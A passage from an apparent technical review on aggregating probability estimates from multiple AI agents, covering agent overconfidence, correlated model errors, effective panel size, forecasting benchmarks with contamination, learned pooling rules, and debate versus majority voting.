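Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three coding models 100 difficult programming tasks. At several points, a separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success:

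| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate a quarter of the way through | Three quarters of the way through | After the patch was finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 17% | 61% |

All three models were far too optimistic about finished patches and could hardly tell good patches from bad ones. Given one success and one failure, GPT-5.2-Codex gave the success a higher probability 58% of the time, compared with 55% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 51% for Gemini 3 Pro. Guessing would give 50%. The models' confidence dropped during the work by about the same amount for successes and failures, so the drop was little help in telling them apart.

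A plausible-looking patch seems to raise the reviewing agent's confidence. In one case, a reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of being correct. Another reviewer, told to look for bugs, gave it 25% because a different function would still omit the new field, and the fix did fail. Across all tasks, the instructions to look for bugs reduced the calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and the observed success rate) from 42 to 30 points for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 37 to 24 points for Claude Opus 4.5.

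For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instructions lowered the estimates for good and bad patches about equally. Recalibrating the original estimates against known outcomes worked much better, leaving an error of only 1 point. But recalibration can't make the estimates better at distinguishing good patches from bad. If a model rates the two almost alike, its corrected estimates will all be close to its overall success rate. Overconfidence also occurs outside coding. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found GPT-5.1 overconfident on five agent benchmarks, with calibration errors of 24 to 66 points.

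In event forecasting, by contrast, merged forecasts are often too cautious. Ranjan and Gneiting proved that averaging makes them so even when every agent is calibrated.

These findings can both be true because a set of estimates can be wrong in its level or in its spread. The coding agents' estimates were too high on average. An overly cautious set of forecasts may have the right average but differ too little between likely and unlikely events. The same estimates can have both faults. Suppose an agent gives easy tasks a 70% chance of success and hard tasks 60%, but completes 50% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Its estimates are too high and too close together. The error can also depend on when the agent is asked. Claude Opus 4.5's estimates were too low three quarters of the way through its tasks and too high once they were finished.

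An orchestrator can correct both faults with one formula:

corrected log-odds = a + b × stated log-odds

If estimates are too high, a should be negative, and if merged forecasts are too cautious, b should be above 1. Extremizing GPT-5.2-Codex's 73% with a b above 1 would move it even further from the true 35%, so the orchestrator should fit a and b separately for each kind of question. The fitted values may stop working when the questions change. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists calibration under such shifts as an open problem.

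### How often different models make the same mistake

Correcting each subagent's probabilities separately doesn't prevent them from all being wrong about the same task. Before starting the programming tasks, the three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested agreed in 87% of cases on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured shared mistakes on a much larger scale. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models will often agree by being right. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the two wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each model had picked a wrong option at random. Among 349 models on another, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company or with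 the same architecture shared more of their mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, a panel will therefore make fewer errors, but a second model may be less likely to catch those that remain.

Random guessing is a weak baseline for measuring excess agreement between models, since some wrong answers tempt almost any reasoner. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that estimates of excess agreement depend heavily on how independence is defined and which models and questions are included. This matters less to an orchestrator, because a tempting wrong answer misleads the panel whatever makes it tempting.

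In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that the share of questions on which every model fails limits what any combination can achieve. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the legal questions, so the vote fell far short of that limit. More votes may not help, because *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) found that extra samples reinforce shared misconceptions when nothing checks the answers.

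Different models also make similar forecasts of real events. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) compared five models on 113 questions. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar probabilities, while Grok 4's differed more. Grok 4 ranked third on its own, but it was the hardest model to replace in the best team. Similarity here means correlation between the models' predictions, not their errors, and two excellent forecasters' predictions would also correlate. Still, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were close to interchangeable, so a team that already had one gained little from adding the other.

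### How many independent agents a panel is worth

The effective number of agents expresses this overlap as a single figure. Suppose n agents estimate the same quantity. Each agent's error has variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The sum of the errors then has variance nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average error:

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

If the errors were independent, the variance would be σ²/n. The panel is therefore as precise as this number of independent agents:

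n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With nine agents and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 9/5 = 1.8. The formula has the same denominator as Kahn's discount for dependent reports, so the effective number has a similar ceiling, 1/ρ. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that with a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten independent ones.

When measured, a group of answers is often worth little more than one independent answer. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.591, so 30 answers were worth 1.65 independent ones. Thirty answers from the same model were worth only about 1.1 to 1.3. These answers vary independently around the model's typical answer, so averaging them can't correct an error in the typical answer. In this test,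 models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others.

*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 between the errors of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek when they recommended stock trades, which made the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent models. A majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as a single model. If the errors had been independent, it would have been right 64.9% of the time. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine leading models from seven families judge whether one text follows from another. Their nine votes were equivalent to about two independent votes.

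The effective number measures how much a panel's result varies, not how often it is wrong. Suppose each model is right 80% of the time on ordinary questions, but one question in ten contains a misleading detail that lowers its accuracy to 30%. If the models' errors are otherwise independent, the majority of a large panel will be right on almost every ordinary question and wrong on almost every misleading one. Adding models therefore lowers the error rate from 25% for a single model to about 10%, but no further. Similarly, *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) shows that when agents with the same base model read the same source, adding agents removes neither the errors in the source nor the agents' shared errors in reading it.

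An orchestrator can estimate these correlations from past questions. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* used 174,384 votes by 28 models on four yes-or-no benchmarks. A model of shared errors fitted to half the questions explained 97% of the variation in committees' losses on the other half, compared with 84% for a model that assumed independent errors.

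### Estimating whether a panel's answer is correct

Correlations can also vary from question to question, and they usually rise when agents read one another's answers. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for such cases, CAGE-CAL, which estimates the probability that a panel's most common answer is correct. The agents were built from four small open-weight models and five ways of prompting. They worked independently, debated, answered one after another in a chain, reported to a central agent, or passed answers up a tree.

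The share of votes for an answer can understate or overstate the chance that it is right. When independent agents get a school mathematics problem wrong, they tend to give different wrong answers, so even a small plurality is often right. On questions about common misconceptions, 32% of the agents that had been right on their own gave a wrong answer in a chain, so a large majority on such questions is less reliable than it looks.

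CAGE-CAL works as follows:

1. The same agents answer the question twice, once independently and once with communication. The independent run is the counterfactual, because it indicates what the panel would have answered without communication.
2. For each run, the method builds a graph with one point per agent. The point records the agent's answer, its confidence (based on token probabilities) and whether it voted with the plurality.
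3. Links between agents record whether one could read the other's answer, and how strongly their successes and failures were correlated on the 20 most similar training questions. Further links group agents that share a model, a prompting method or an answer.
4. A neural network summarizes each graph as a list of numbers. From the two lists and the difference between them, it calculates the probability that the panel's answer is correct.

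The table shows results averaged over five benchmarks. The last column gives the chance that a correct panel answer gets a higher score than an incorrect one.

| Method | Calibration error, in points | Correct answer scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 18.0 | 72.8% |
| Share of votes, recalibrated | 7.0 | 72.6% |
| DiscoUQ-LLM, trained on patterns of disagreement | 7.1 | 73.5% |
| CAGE-CAL | 5.6 | 83.6% |

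Recalibration removes most of the calibration error, but it doesn't help separate well-founded agreement from shared mistakes. CAGE-CAL separates them much better, and it also works for communication patterns that were not in its training data. On those patterns, its calibration error rose only to 6.6 points, while DiscoUQ-LLM's rose to 15.8.

The counterfactual run, in which the agents work independently, contributes little. With only the graph of the actual panel, a correct answer scored higher than an incorrect one 81.3% of the time. Adding the counterfactual run raised this to 81.9%, a smaller change than the variation between repeated runs. Most of the improvement comes from the graph of the actual panel, which includes which agents tend to fail together. An orchestrator whose subagents never communicate would have two identical graphs, but this result suggests it would lose little.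 It would still need past questions with known answers to train the method.

Huang and colleagues also estimated how much different factors make agents succeed and fail together. Two agents with different models and prompting methods had a correlation of 0.35 even when they worked independently. Sharing a model added 0.10, while sharing a prompting method added only 0.01. Debate added 0.12 and a chain added 0.18. By the formula above, 15 agents with a correlation of 0.35 are equivalent to about 2.5 independent ones, and a chain reduces this to about 1.8. An orchestrator that wants independent reports should therefore vary the models before the prompts, and collect every answer before any subagent sees another's.

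## Forecasting tests of averages, log-odds pools and learned weights

Researchers can test pooling rules on questions about future events. In the simplest test, they ask several models for the probability of each event, merge the answers with each rule, and score the merged probabilities once the outcomes are known. The usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the merged probability and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

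### Keeping the answers out of the test

Waiting for questions to resolve can take months, so many researchers test on past questions. These tests are only valid if the questions resolved after the models' training data ends. Otherwise a model may recall the outcome instead of forecasting it, which *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes as temporal knowledge leakage.

A model that can search the web may also find the answer there, and limiting the search by date doesn't always help. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a date-limited search that returned an article on the mechanics of the Electoral College, relevant to the query only because of the events of January 6, 2021. The choice of questions can leak information too. If a company closed in 2024, someone writing questions later is unlikely to ask about its 2025 results, though it could have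 been a reasonable question in 2024.

Live tests avoid these problems. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger et al., 2024) reports an early one, in which 12 models answered 31 open questions from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' median answer scored 0.20, close to the 0.19 of a crowd of 925 people. GPT-4 alone scored better, at 0.15, but 31 questions are too few to establish that it was really better than the median.

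It is normal for a crowd to beat its typical member and lose to its best one. For averages, Aitchison and colleagues use an exact identity:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − average squared distance of the members from the average

If two models report 0.8 and 0.4 and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.36, which average 0.20. Each report is 0.2 away from the average of 0.6, so the second term is 0.04. The squared error of the average forecast is therefore 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.16, which is lower than the models' mean error of 0.20 but higher than the first model's 0.04.

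Schoenegger and colleagues also showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median human forecast and asked them to revise their own. Both models' forecasts improved, but averaging each model's first forecast with the human median worked better. For GPT-4, the average scored 0.13 and the revised forecast 0.14 (lower is better).

### Fifteen models and 94 clean questions

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) compared more rules on a larger set of questions. Fifteen models answered 254 yes-or-no questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Ten ran on companies' servers, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and five were small enough to run locally. None could search the web. The latest training cutoff among the models was August 2025, so Douven treated the 94 questions that resolved after September 1, 2025 as ones whose answers could not have been in the training data.

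Two of the rules, logistic regression and a neural network, were trained on the other 160 questions. Logistic regression multiplies each model's probability by a fitted coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum from log-odds to a probability. The neural network can also respond to combinations of reports. The four fixed rules needed no training. For yes-or-no questions, averaging log-odds is the same as equal-weight logarithmic pooling. The harmonic mean averages 1/p and inverts the result. It isn't coherent, because its probabilities for yes and no can sum to less than 1. For example, reports of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18 for yes and 0.18 for no.

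The table shows the Brier scores on the clean questions. Douven says only that the log-odds and harmonic means of all 15 models did worse than the median.

| Rule | All 15 models | 10 hosted models | 5 small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.241 | – | – |
| Neural network | 0.264 | – | – |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.313 | 0.312 | 0.340 |
| Median | 0.343 | 0.343 | 0.354 |
| Log-odds mean | above 0.343 | 0.360 | 0.378 |
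| Harmonic mean | above 0.343 | 0.378 | 0.368 |

The two learned rules performed about equally well. Logistic regression had the better Brier score, while the neural network slightly more often gave events that happened a higher probability than events that didn't (66% versus 63%). Douven concludes that a weighted sum provides most of the benefit.

However, only logistic regression beat the score of 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%, and only by 0.009. The arithmetic mean ranked events no better than chance, so moving away from 50% only made its score worse. Much of the learned rules' advantage may therefore come from staying closer to 50%. A formula that Douven extracted from a neural network also suggests this. It subtracts Claude Haiku 4.5's probability from Gemini Pro's and treats the difference as log-odds. The difference lies between −1 and 1, so the formula's forecasts stay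 between 0.27 and 0.73. It scored 0.243 on the clean questions, almost as good as logistic regression with 15 models, although about half of those questions were used to produce it. Staying close to 50% can't explain the whole advantage, because moving every forecast toward 50% doesn't change their ranking. The learned rules seem to have found some real signal as well.

Overconfidence also explains why the log-odds mean did worse than the arithmetic mean. If two models give probabilities of 0.99 and 0.6, the arithmetic mean is 0.795 and the log-odds mean is 0.924. If the event does not happen, their squared errors are 0.63 and 0.85. The log-odds mean gives extreme probabilities more influence, which helps only if they are well founded.

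Nine of the fifteen coefficients in the logistic regression were negative, so the merged probability falls when one of those nine models raises its own. Models whose errors were less correlated with the others' tended to have coefficients further from zero (a correlation of 0.48), while a model's accuracy was almost unrelated to the size of its coefficient. These patterns are suggestive at best, because there were only 15 models.

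### What contamination did to the ranking

On the 208 questions that Douven collected first, many of which resolved before the models' cutoffs, the hosted models' average scored 0.254 and the small models' average scored 0.345, a gap of 35.8%. On the clean questions, the small models' score hardly changed, but the hosted models' score worsened and the gap was 8.9%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth, and Llama 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth.

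Without search, even a strong model knows little about events after its cutoff, so this doesn't mean that frontier models are barely better at forecasting. But an orchestrator should check the dates of old questions before using them to set weights. Douven's learned rules may have this problem, since they were trained on the potentially contaminated questions.

### Two weaker models against the strongest

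Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tested whether two models together can match a model that is better than either. They used ForecastBench, which collects forecasts before the outcomes are known and so, as Epoch AI explains, rules out contamination. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, and others are generated from data such as stock prices.

Their data covered 70 forecasters in 16 overlapping groups. The members of each group had all answered at least 1,000 of the same questions. In each group, Peng and colleagues took the forecaster with the best Brier score as the benchmark and tested every pair of weaker ones, 1,121 pairs in all. They fitted two coefficients for each pair on half of the questions and scored the pair on the other half. The two learned rules were:

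- Linear: merged probability = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂, capped at 1
- Log-odds: merged log-odds = w₁ × log-odds of p₁ + w₂ × log-odds of p₂

The coefficients can't be negative, but they need not sum to 1.

| Rule | Groups in which some pair matched or beat the benchmark | Pairs that did so | Pairs that matched or beat both members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned linear | 11 of 16 | 28.1% | 95.7% |
| Learned log-odds | 8 of 16 | 7.5% | 91.2% |
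| Arithmetic mean | 8 of 16 | 6.2% | 65.7% |
| Log-odds mean | 8 of 16 | 4.6% | 61.5% |
| Harmonic mean | 8 of 16 | 4.1% | 58.7% |
| Precision rule | 10 of 16 | 4.3% | 58.7% |

The precision rule is a fixed formula that gives more weight to reports near 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues' worst-case log-odds rule, also a fixed formula, succeeded in 9 groups and for 3.9% of pairs.

Success in 11 of 16 groups is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Peng and colleagues picked the best pair in each group by its score on the test questions. The largest group has 18 forecasters and so 136 weaker pairs, some of which will do well by luck. The precision rule succeeded in 10 groups even though it succeeded for only 4.3% of pairs, which shows how easy the group standard is to meet. If each pair had an independent 4.3% chance of success, a group with the average 70 pairs would contain at least one success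 95% of the time. Real pairs share members and questions, so the true figure is lower.

Peng and colleagues also chose the benchmark by its test score, which creates a bias in the other direction because part of its lead may be luck. But an orchestrator has to choose its agents before it knows the outcomes, so the share of successful pairs is more useful to it. With learned linear coefficients, a weaker pair chosen at random would have scored worse than the strongest model 72% of the time, though it would have come within 5% of that model's score 65% of the time.

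Luck can't explain the whole advantage of the learned linear rule. It succeeded for almost four times as many pairs as the learned log-odds rule, though both were tested on the same pairs. When Peng and colleagues required 4,000 shared questions per group, the linear rule succeeded for 65 of 97 pairs.

### What the learned coefficients correct

Part of this advantage comes from correcting the forecasts' overall level, which has little to do with combining models. In one group, the best pair was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a coefficient of 0.45, and Mistral Large, with 0.23. Because the coefficients sum to 0.68, the merged probability is 0.61 when both models report 0.9, and 0.34 when both report 0.5. Lowering every forecast like this helps if the models' forecasts are too high on average. The 12 models in the 2024 study had an average forecast of 57% on questions of which 45% resolved yes.

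The learned log-odds rule can't make this correction because it has no constant term, so two reports of 0.5 always give 0.5. In this group, the linear rule succeeded for 27 of 28 pairs and the log-odds rule for 2. A log-odds rule with a constant might have done much better, so this is not a clean test of averaging probabilities against averaging log-odds.

Other coefficients in the study support this explanation. In the five groups with the clearest gains, the best pair's linear coefficients summed to between 0.66 and 0.79. In the seven groups that include Claude Haiku 4.5, where most models are newer, they summed to about 1, which makes the rule close to an ordinary weighted average. In a separate analysis of finance questions, one of the winning pairs gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a coefficient of 0.54 and its partner zero, so the combined forecast was just Sonnet's probability cut almost in half.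 It scored 0.201 against the benchmark's 0.247.

Peng and colleagues tested whether recalibrating single models would be enough. The best recalibrated model matched the benchmark in 7 of the 16 groups, but matched the best pair in only 2. So combining models probably adds something beyond recalibration. The test somewhat favors pairs, though, because each group has far more pairs than single models to pick the best from. The recalibration also used a curve in log-odds, whereas the linear rule multiplies the probabilities themselves. A closer comparison would fit one linear coefficient to each single model.

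Larger teams did little better. With the learned linear rule, some team matched the benchmark in 11 groups for teams of two, 12 for teams of three, and 11 for teams of four or five. With the log-odds rule, the count rose from 8 groups for teams of two to 11 for teams of three, then stayed at 11 for larger teams. The largest group has 6,188 possible teams of five, which gave many more chances for one to match by luck, but the count still didn't rise. High error correlations would explain this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between different models' forecasting errors, which makes three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones under the formula for the effective number.

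### Forecasters that search for evidence

An orchestrator's subagents can usually look things up. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) tested a search-enabled forecasting agent on 400 past questions from ForecastBench. A filter removed search results that revealed later events, and a second check found that only 1.5% of the remaining results still did.

Murphy ran the agent five times on each question and merged the five forecasts. Averaging their log-odds was slightly more accurate than averaging their probabilities, the opposite of Douven's result. This is probably because Murphy's forecasts were much better than Douven's and the agent normally kept them between 2% and 98%, so extreme forecasts reduced accuracy less. Murphy also tried moving the merged forecast toward 50% when the runs disagreed, but the tuning procedure set the size of this adjustment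 to zero.

One question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. The five forecasts averaged 0.57, but one run gave 0.28 because it found that the site uses static map images, which someone has to edit by hand. The name didn't appear in time. A rule that uses only the five numbers can't take into account that one of them rests on the decisive fact.

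Murphy also tried the kind of Bayesian program that Papamarkou and colleagues propose. After each search, a model rated from 0 to 10 how typical the results would be if the answer were yes and if it were no. The program turned the ratings into a likelihood ratio, raised it to an exponent and updated the odds. On 80 questions, the best version had a Brier score of about 0.117, better than the 0.136 from starting probabilities alone but worse than the 0.088 from letting the agent update and state its own forecasts. Its best exponent was 0.35, far below the 1 that would suit accurate and independent evidence. This isn't a full test of the proposal, which recommends learning likelihoods from past outcomes instead of asking a model to rate them.

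Aitchison and colleagues compared 101 possible combinations of five forecasts per question. The best average used two forecasts from a model fine-tuned for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. They selected and scored it on the same 113 questions, so its lead may be partly luck, as with Peng and colleagues' best pairs.

Forecasters on ForecastBench often see the current market price, so they share a large piece of evidence. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that none of 527 forecasters had beaten the price they were given, after correcting for the number of tests. An orchestrator could treat the price as one more report instead of multiplying such forecasts, since *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that combining its system with the market price beat the price alone.

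In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranked a system from the company Cassi first on the leaderboard. The system's final forecast comes from a language model that reads the reasoning of several others. The system also uses its own search and filtering methods, so its rank doesn't show how much its way of combining forecasts helped, or which combining rule is best.

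### Which axioms these tests can check

The learned log-odds rule is externally Bayesian only if its coefficients sum to 1. For one successful pair, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B, they sum to 1.58. News that is four times as likely under yes as under no then multiplies the merged odds by 4^1.58, or about 8.9, if both models update before the merger, but by 4 if the orchestrator merges first and then updates. An orchestrator should therefore apply learned coefficients only to reports made at the same stage as those in the training data, for example after every agent has read the shared news.

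The conflict is much smaller in most groups. Across the 16 groups, the best pair's log-odds coefficients sum to between 0.76 and 1.58, with a median of 1.01. Under the multiplicative pool with even prior odds, they would sum to 2. The data for these pairs therefore favor something close to a logarithmic pool, whether because the models share evidence or because they are overconfident.

A more basic problem with the learned linear rule is that its probability for an event depends on whether the question asks if the event will happen or if it will fail to happen. With the coefficients for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large, two reports of 0.9 that an event will happen give 0.61. If the orchestrator asks whether the event will fail to happen, the same models should report 0.1. The rule turns this into 0.07, which implies a probability of 0.93 that the event will happen. The coefficients therefore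 work only for questions phrased like those in the training data. A rule that adds a fitted constant to the log-odds can avoid this problem if the orchestrator reverses the constant's sign whenever it reverses the question.

Separate yes-or-no questions hardly test marginalization or independence preservation. ForecastBench has some combination questions, such as whether it will rain in both of two cities or only in the first. If two models give coherent probabilities to all four combinations, their ordinary averages sum to 1, but the coefficients above would give probabilities that sum to 0.68. Peng and colleagues merge the forecasts for each part of a combination question separately and include the results in the same overall score as the ordinary questions. Scoring the combinations on their own, using pooling rules that return a full joint distribution, would show whether preserving independence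 where the models agree on it makes forecasts more accurate.

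## Experiments on debate between agents

Two agents each watch a different fair coin being tossed, and an orchestrator asks both for the probability that the coins match. As in the earlier example of the two connector types, each agent reports 0.5 whatever it saw, so no pooling rule can find the answer. But if the agents tell each other what they saw, both know whether the coins match.

Debate could help an orchestrator in the same way, by revealing facts that the subagents' probabilities don't convey. In most experiments, however, all the agents read the same question and have no private facts to share, which explains many of the results.

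### When rational agents agree

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two Bayesian agents have the same prior, and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each agent knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

The proof starts with the set of all situations compatible with the agents' common knowledge. A's possible observations divide this set into parts. A must assign the event the same probability q in every part, since otherwise A's probability would not be common knowledge. The event's probability over the whole set is therefore q as well. B's observations divide the set differently, but the same reasoning applies, so B's probability must also be q.

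In 1982 John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that agents can get to this point by taking turns stating their probabilities and updating on what they hear. If the number of possible observations is finite, they agree after a finite number of steps. But they can agree without pooling all their information. In the coin example, both agents start by saying 0.5, neither learns anything from hearing it, and they stay at 0.5 even though their combined information would reveal the answer.

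Fair coins are a special case. If B's coin lands heads 70% of the time, A reports 0.7 after seeing heads and 0.3 after seeing tails, so its report reveals what it saw. The same can happen in the outage example, where agents A and B both gave the memory leak a probability of 0.5. If B knows A's likelihoods, it can work out that A would have reported 0.17 if the threads had not frozen, and so infer from the 0.5 that they did. A can infer the slow decline from B's report in the same way, and both should move to 0.758, the probability that Bayes' rule gives for the two findings together. Subagents that took their matching numbers as agreement would stop at 0.5, so it is safer to have them exchange the findings.

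Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that such a conversation can be short. When B hears A's estimate and updates correctly, B's new estimate has a lower expected squared error than A's, by an amount equal to the expected squared gap between the two estimates. The same is true when A hears B's reply. A probability's expected squared error is between 0 and 1, so the gaps can't stay large. About 100 messages are always enough to bring the typical gap down to 0.1, however much the agents know.

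Language models don't update this reliably. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel, Gupta and Roth (2024) replace perfect rationality with weaker calibration conditions on each side of the conversation and still recover Aaronson's result. An orchestrator could check its records for something similar. When a subagent said 0.7 after hearing a peer say 0.9, the event should have happened about 70% of the time.

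### Debate compared with a simple vote

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested whether debate adds anything to a vote. Five copies of a model answered questions from seven benchmarks, which covered arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, common sense, text continuation and choosing the better of two replies. In the vote, the most common first answer won. In the debates, the agents revised their answers for two, three or five rounds before a final vote. Choi and colleagues tried three layouts: every agent read all the others' answers, every agent read only some of the others' answers, or a central agent collected the answers and wrote the update.

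The table shows average accuracy in percent, using the best number of rounds for each layout.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote of five | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Debate, everyone reads everyone | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Debate, each reads some of the others | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| Debate through a central agent | 66.7 | 60.9 |

Longer debates usually did worse. When all the Qwen agents read one another, accuracy fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five.

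With Qwen, voting beats debate on average only because of one benchmark, which consists of 100 arithmetic expressions like a + b × c + d − e/f. Voting got 99% of them right, while the version of debate with the best overall average got only 76%. Without this benchmark, voting averages 73.2% and debate 73.4%. With Llama, voting still leads by about 2 points when the benchmark is excluded.

Choi and colleagues also found that how researchers extract the agents' final answers from their text can change whether debate or voting scores higher. An earlier extraction method missed many correct answers, and with it debate beat voting on school mathematics by 75% to 67%. When the agents had to give their final answer in a fixed format, voting beat debate by 94% to 89%.

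Both main models are small and date from 2024. In a further test with three GPT-4 agents on four benchmarks, debate and voting never differed by more than 1.6 points, but GPT-4 is also an old model by now. With roles such as doctor or psychologist, the Qwen agents did slightly better in medicine by debating than by voting (84.2% to 82.4%). In mathematics, agents with roles such as economist or lawyer still did better by voting.

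### Why debate can leave accuracy unchanged

To explain these results, Choi and colleagues represent an agent's belief by a count for each possible answer. Suppose the correct answer has a count of 3 and the only alternative has a count of 2. The agent then gives the correct answer with probability 3/5, or 0.6. One round of debate works like this:

1. All five agents start with the same counts, so each is right with probability 0.6.
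2. Each agent reads all five answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's count every time that answer appears.
3. On average, three of the five answers are right. The count for the correct answer therefore rises from 3 to 6 on average, and the total rises from 5 to 10.
4. The expected probability of the correct answer is now 6/10 = 0.6, the same as before.

In general, if an agent's counts add up to S, it gives the correct answer with probability p, and it reads N answers, then

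E[new p] = (S × p + N × p) / (S + N) = p

The probability of the correct answer is therefore a martingale. In a particular debate it can rise to 0.8 if all five answers are right, or fall to 0.4 if only one is.

The term N × p is correct only if the beliefs of the agents whose answers an agent reads average out to its own belief. This is true if all agents start with the same counts and read everyone's answers. It can fail if they start with different beliefs or read only some of the answers.

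A vote can still do better than a single agent, but a debate can make the vote less accurate even if it leaves each agent's accuracy unchanged. With these counts, a vote of five agents is right 68.3% of the time before the debate and 66.7% after one round. The vote gets worse because agents that have read the same answers tend to be right or wrong together.

Despite this result, exchanging evidence can still help, because real evidence raises, on average, the probability given to the correct answer. For example, if two agents start from even odds and each sees an independent clue that is right 80% of the time, each gives the correct answer an average probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 before they talk. After they share their clues, the average is 0.76. This gain is impossible in the counting model, because each answer is a random draw from a belief that all the agents already share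 and so adds no information about the question. The model fits copies of one program that have read the same text much better than it fits subagents that have investigated different things.

Even for such copies, the data only partly fit the theory. The average accuracy of individual agents stayed almost flat over the rounds on most benchmarks, but Qwen's fell from 49% to 40% in formal logic. These figures also leave out the effect of the first exchange, which seems to have done the most damage in arithmetic. A single Qwen agent was right 81% of the time on its own, while agents that had debated for one round were right only 54% of the time, a larger loss than a neutral process can explain.

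### What could make debate better than a vote

Choi and colleagues also tested an ideal case in which agents never gave up a correct answer. After five rounds, Qwen's average was 83%, compared with 77% for the vote. An orchestrator can't do this without knowing the answers, but the test shows that debate needs correct answers to have more influence than wrong ones. When Choi and colleagues used the majority's answer as a stand-in for the correct one, debate improved but stayed just below the vote.

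Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* that debate beats voting under different assumptions. In their model, each answer comes from an underlying understanding of the question, and agents use one another's reasoning to infer which understanding is right. The answers are therefore evidence, unlike in the counting model. The proof requires at least one agent to start with the right understanding. It also treats the agents' responses as independent once that understanding is fixed, which is hard to defend after they have read one another's text. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that copying or shared biases could violate this assumption.

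In their experiments with seven agents and up to ten rounds, debate beat voting in 15 of 22 combinations of model and benchmark, lost in 6 and tied in 1, with an average gain of 0.3 points. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best model in most of the tests, gained on all six benchmarks, and its accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.8% on one that tests whether a judge can tell which reply follows instructions. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 81.8% to 74.0% on a set of reasoning questions. Better models may gain more from debate, but one model is weak evidence for that.

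#### Varied starting answers and stated confidence

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes two changes to debate. First, the model produces ten answers, and the debate starts from five of them, chosen to include as many different answers as possible. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of questions with at least one correct starting answer from 79% to 91%.

Zhu and colleagues say this improves the starting position and leaves the martingale intact, but the counting model doesn't fully support that explanation. If six of the ten answers are right and the other four are wrong in different ways, the most varied five include one right answer and four wrong ones, so agents that only counted answers would move away from the truth. Accuracy still rose above the vote's on most benchmarks, so the agents probably recognize good reasoning at least some of the time.

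In the second change, each agent states its confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. Training rewards agents for high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones, and teaches them to take their peers' confidence into account. Answers therefore no longer all add the same amount. In the earlier example, if right answers have a weight of 1.2 and wrong ones 0.8, three right and two wrong answers raise the belief from 0.6 to (3 + 3.6) / (5 + 5.2) = 0.65.

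If agents are more confident when they are wrong, the same mechanism leads them away from the truth. This is a risk for tasks like the programming problems discussed earlier, where the agents' confidence hardly separated good patches from bad ones. A vote weighted by the same confidence scores might achieve some of the gain without debate.

#### Training agents to judge conflicting answers

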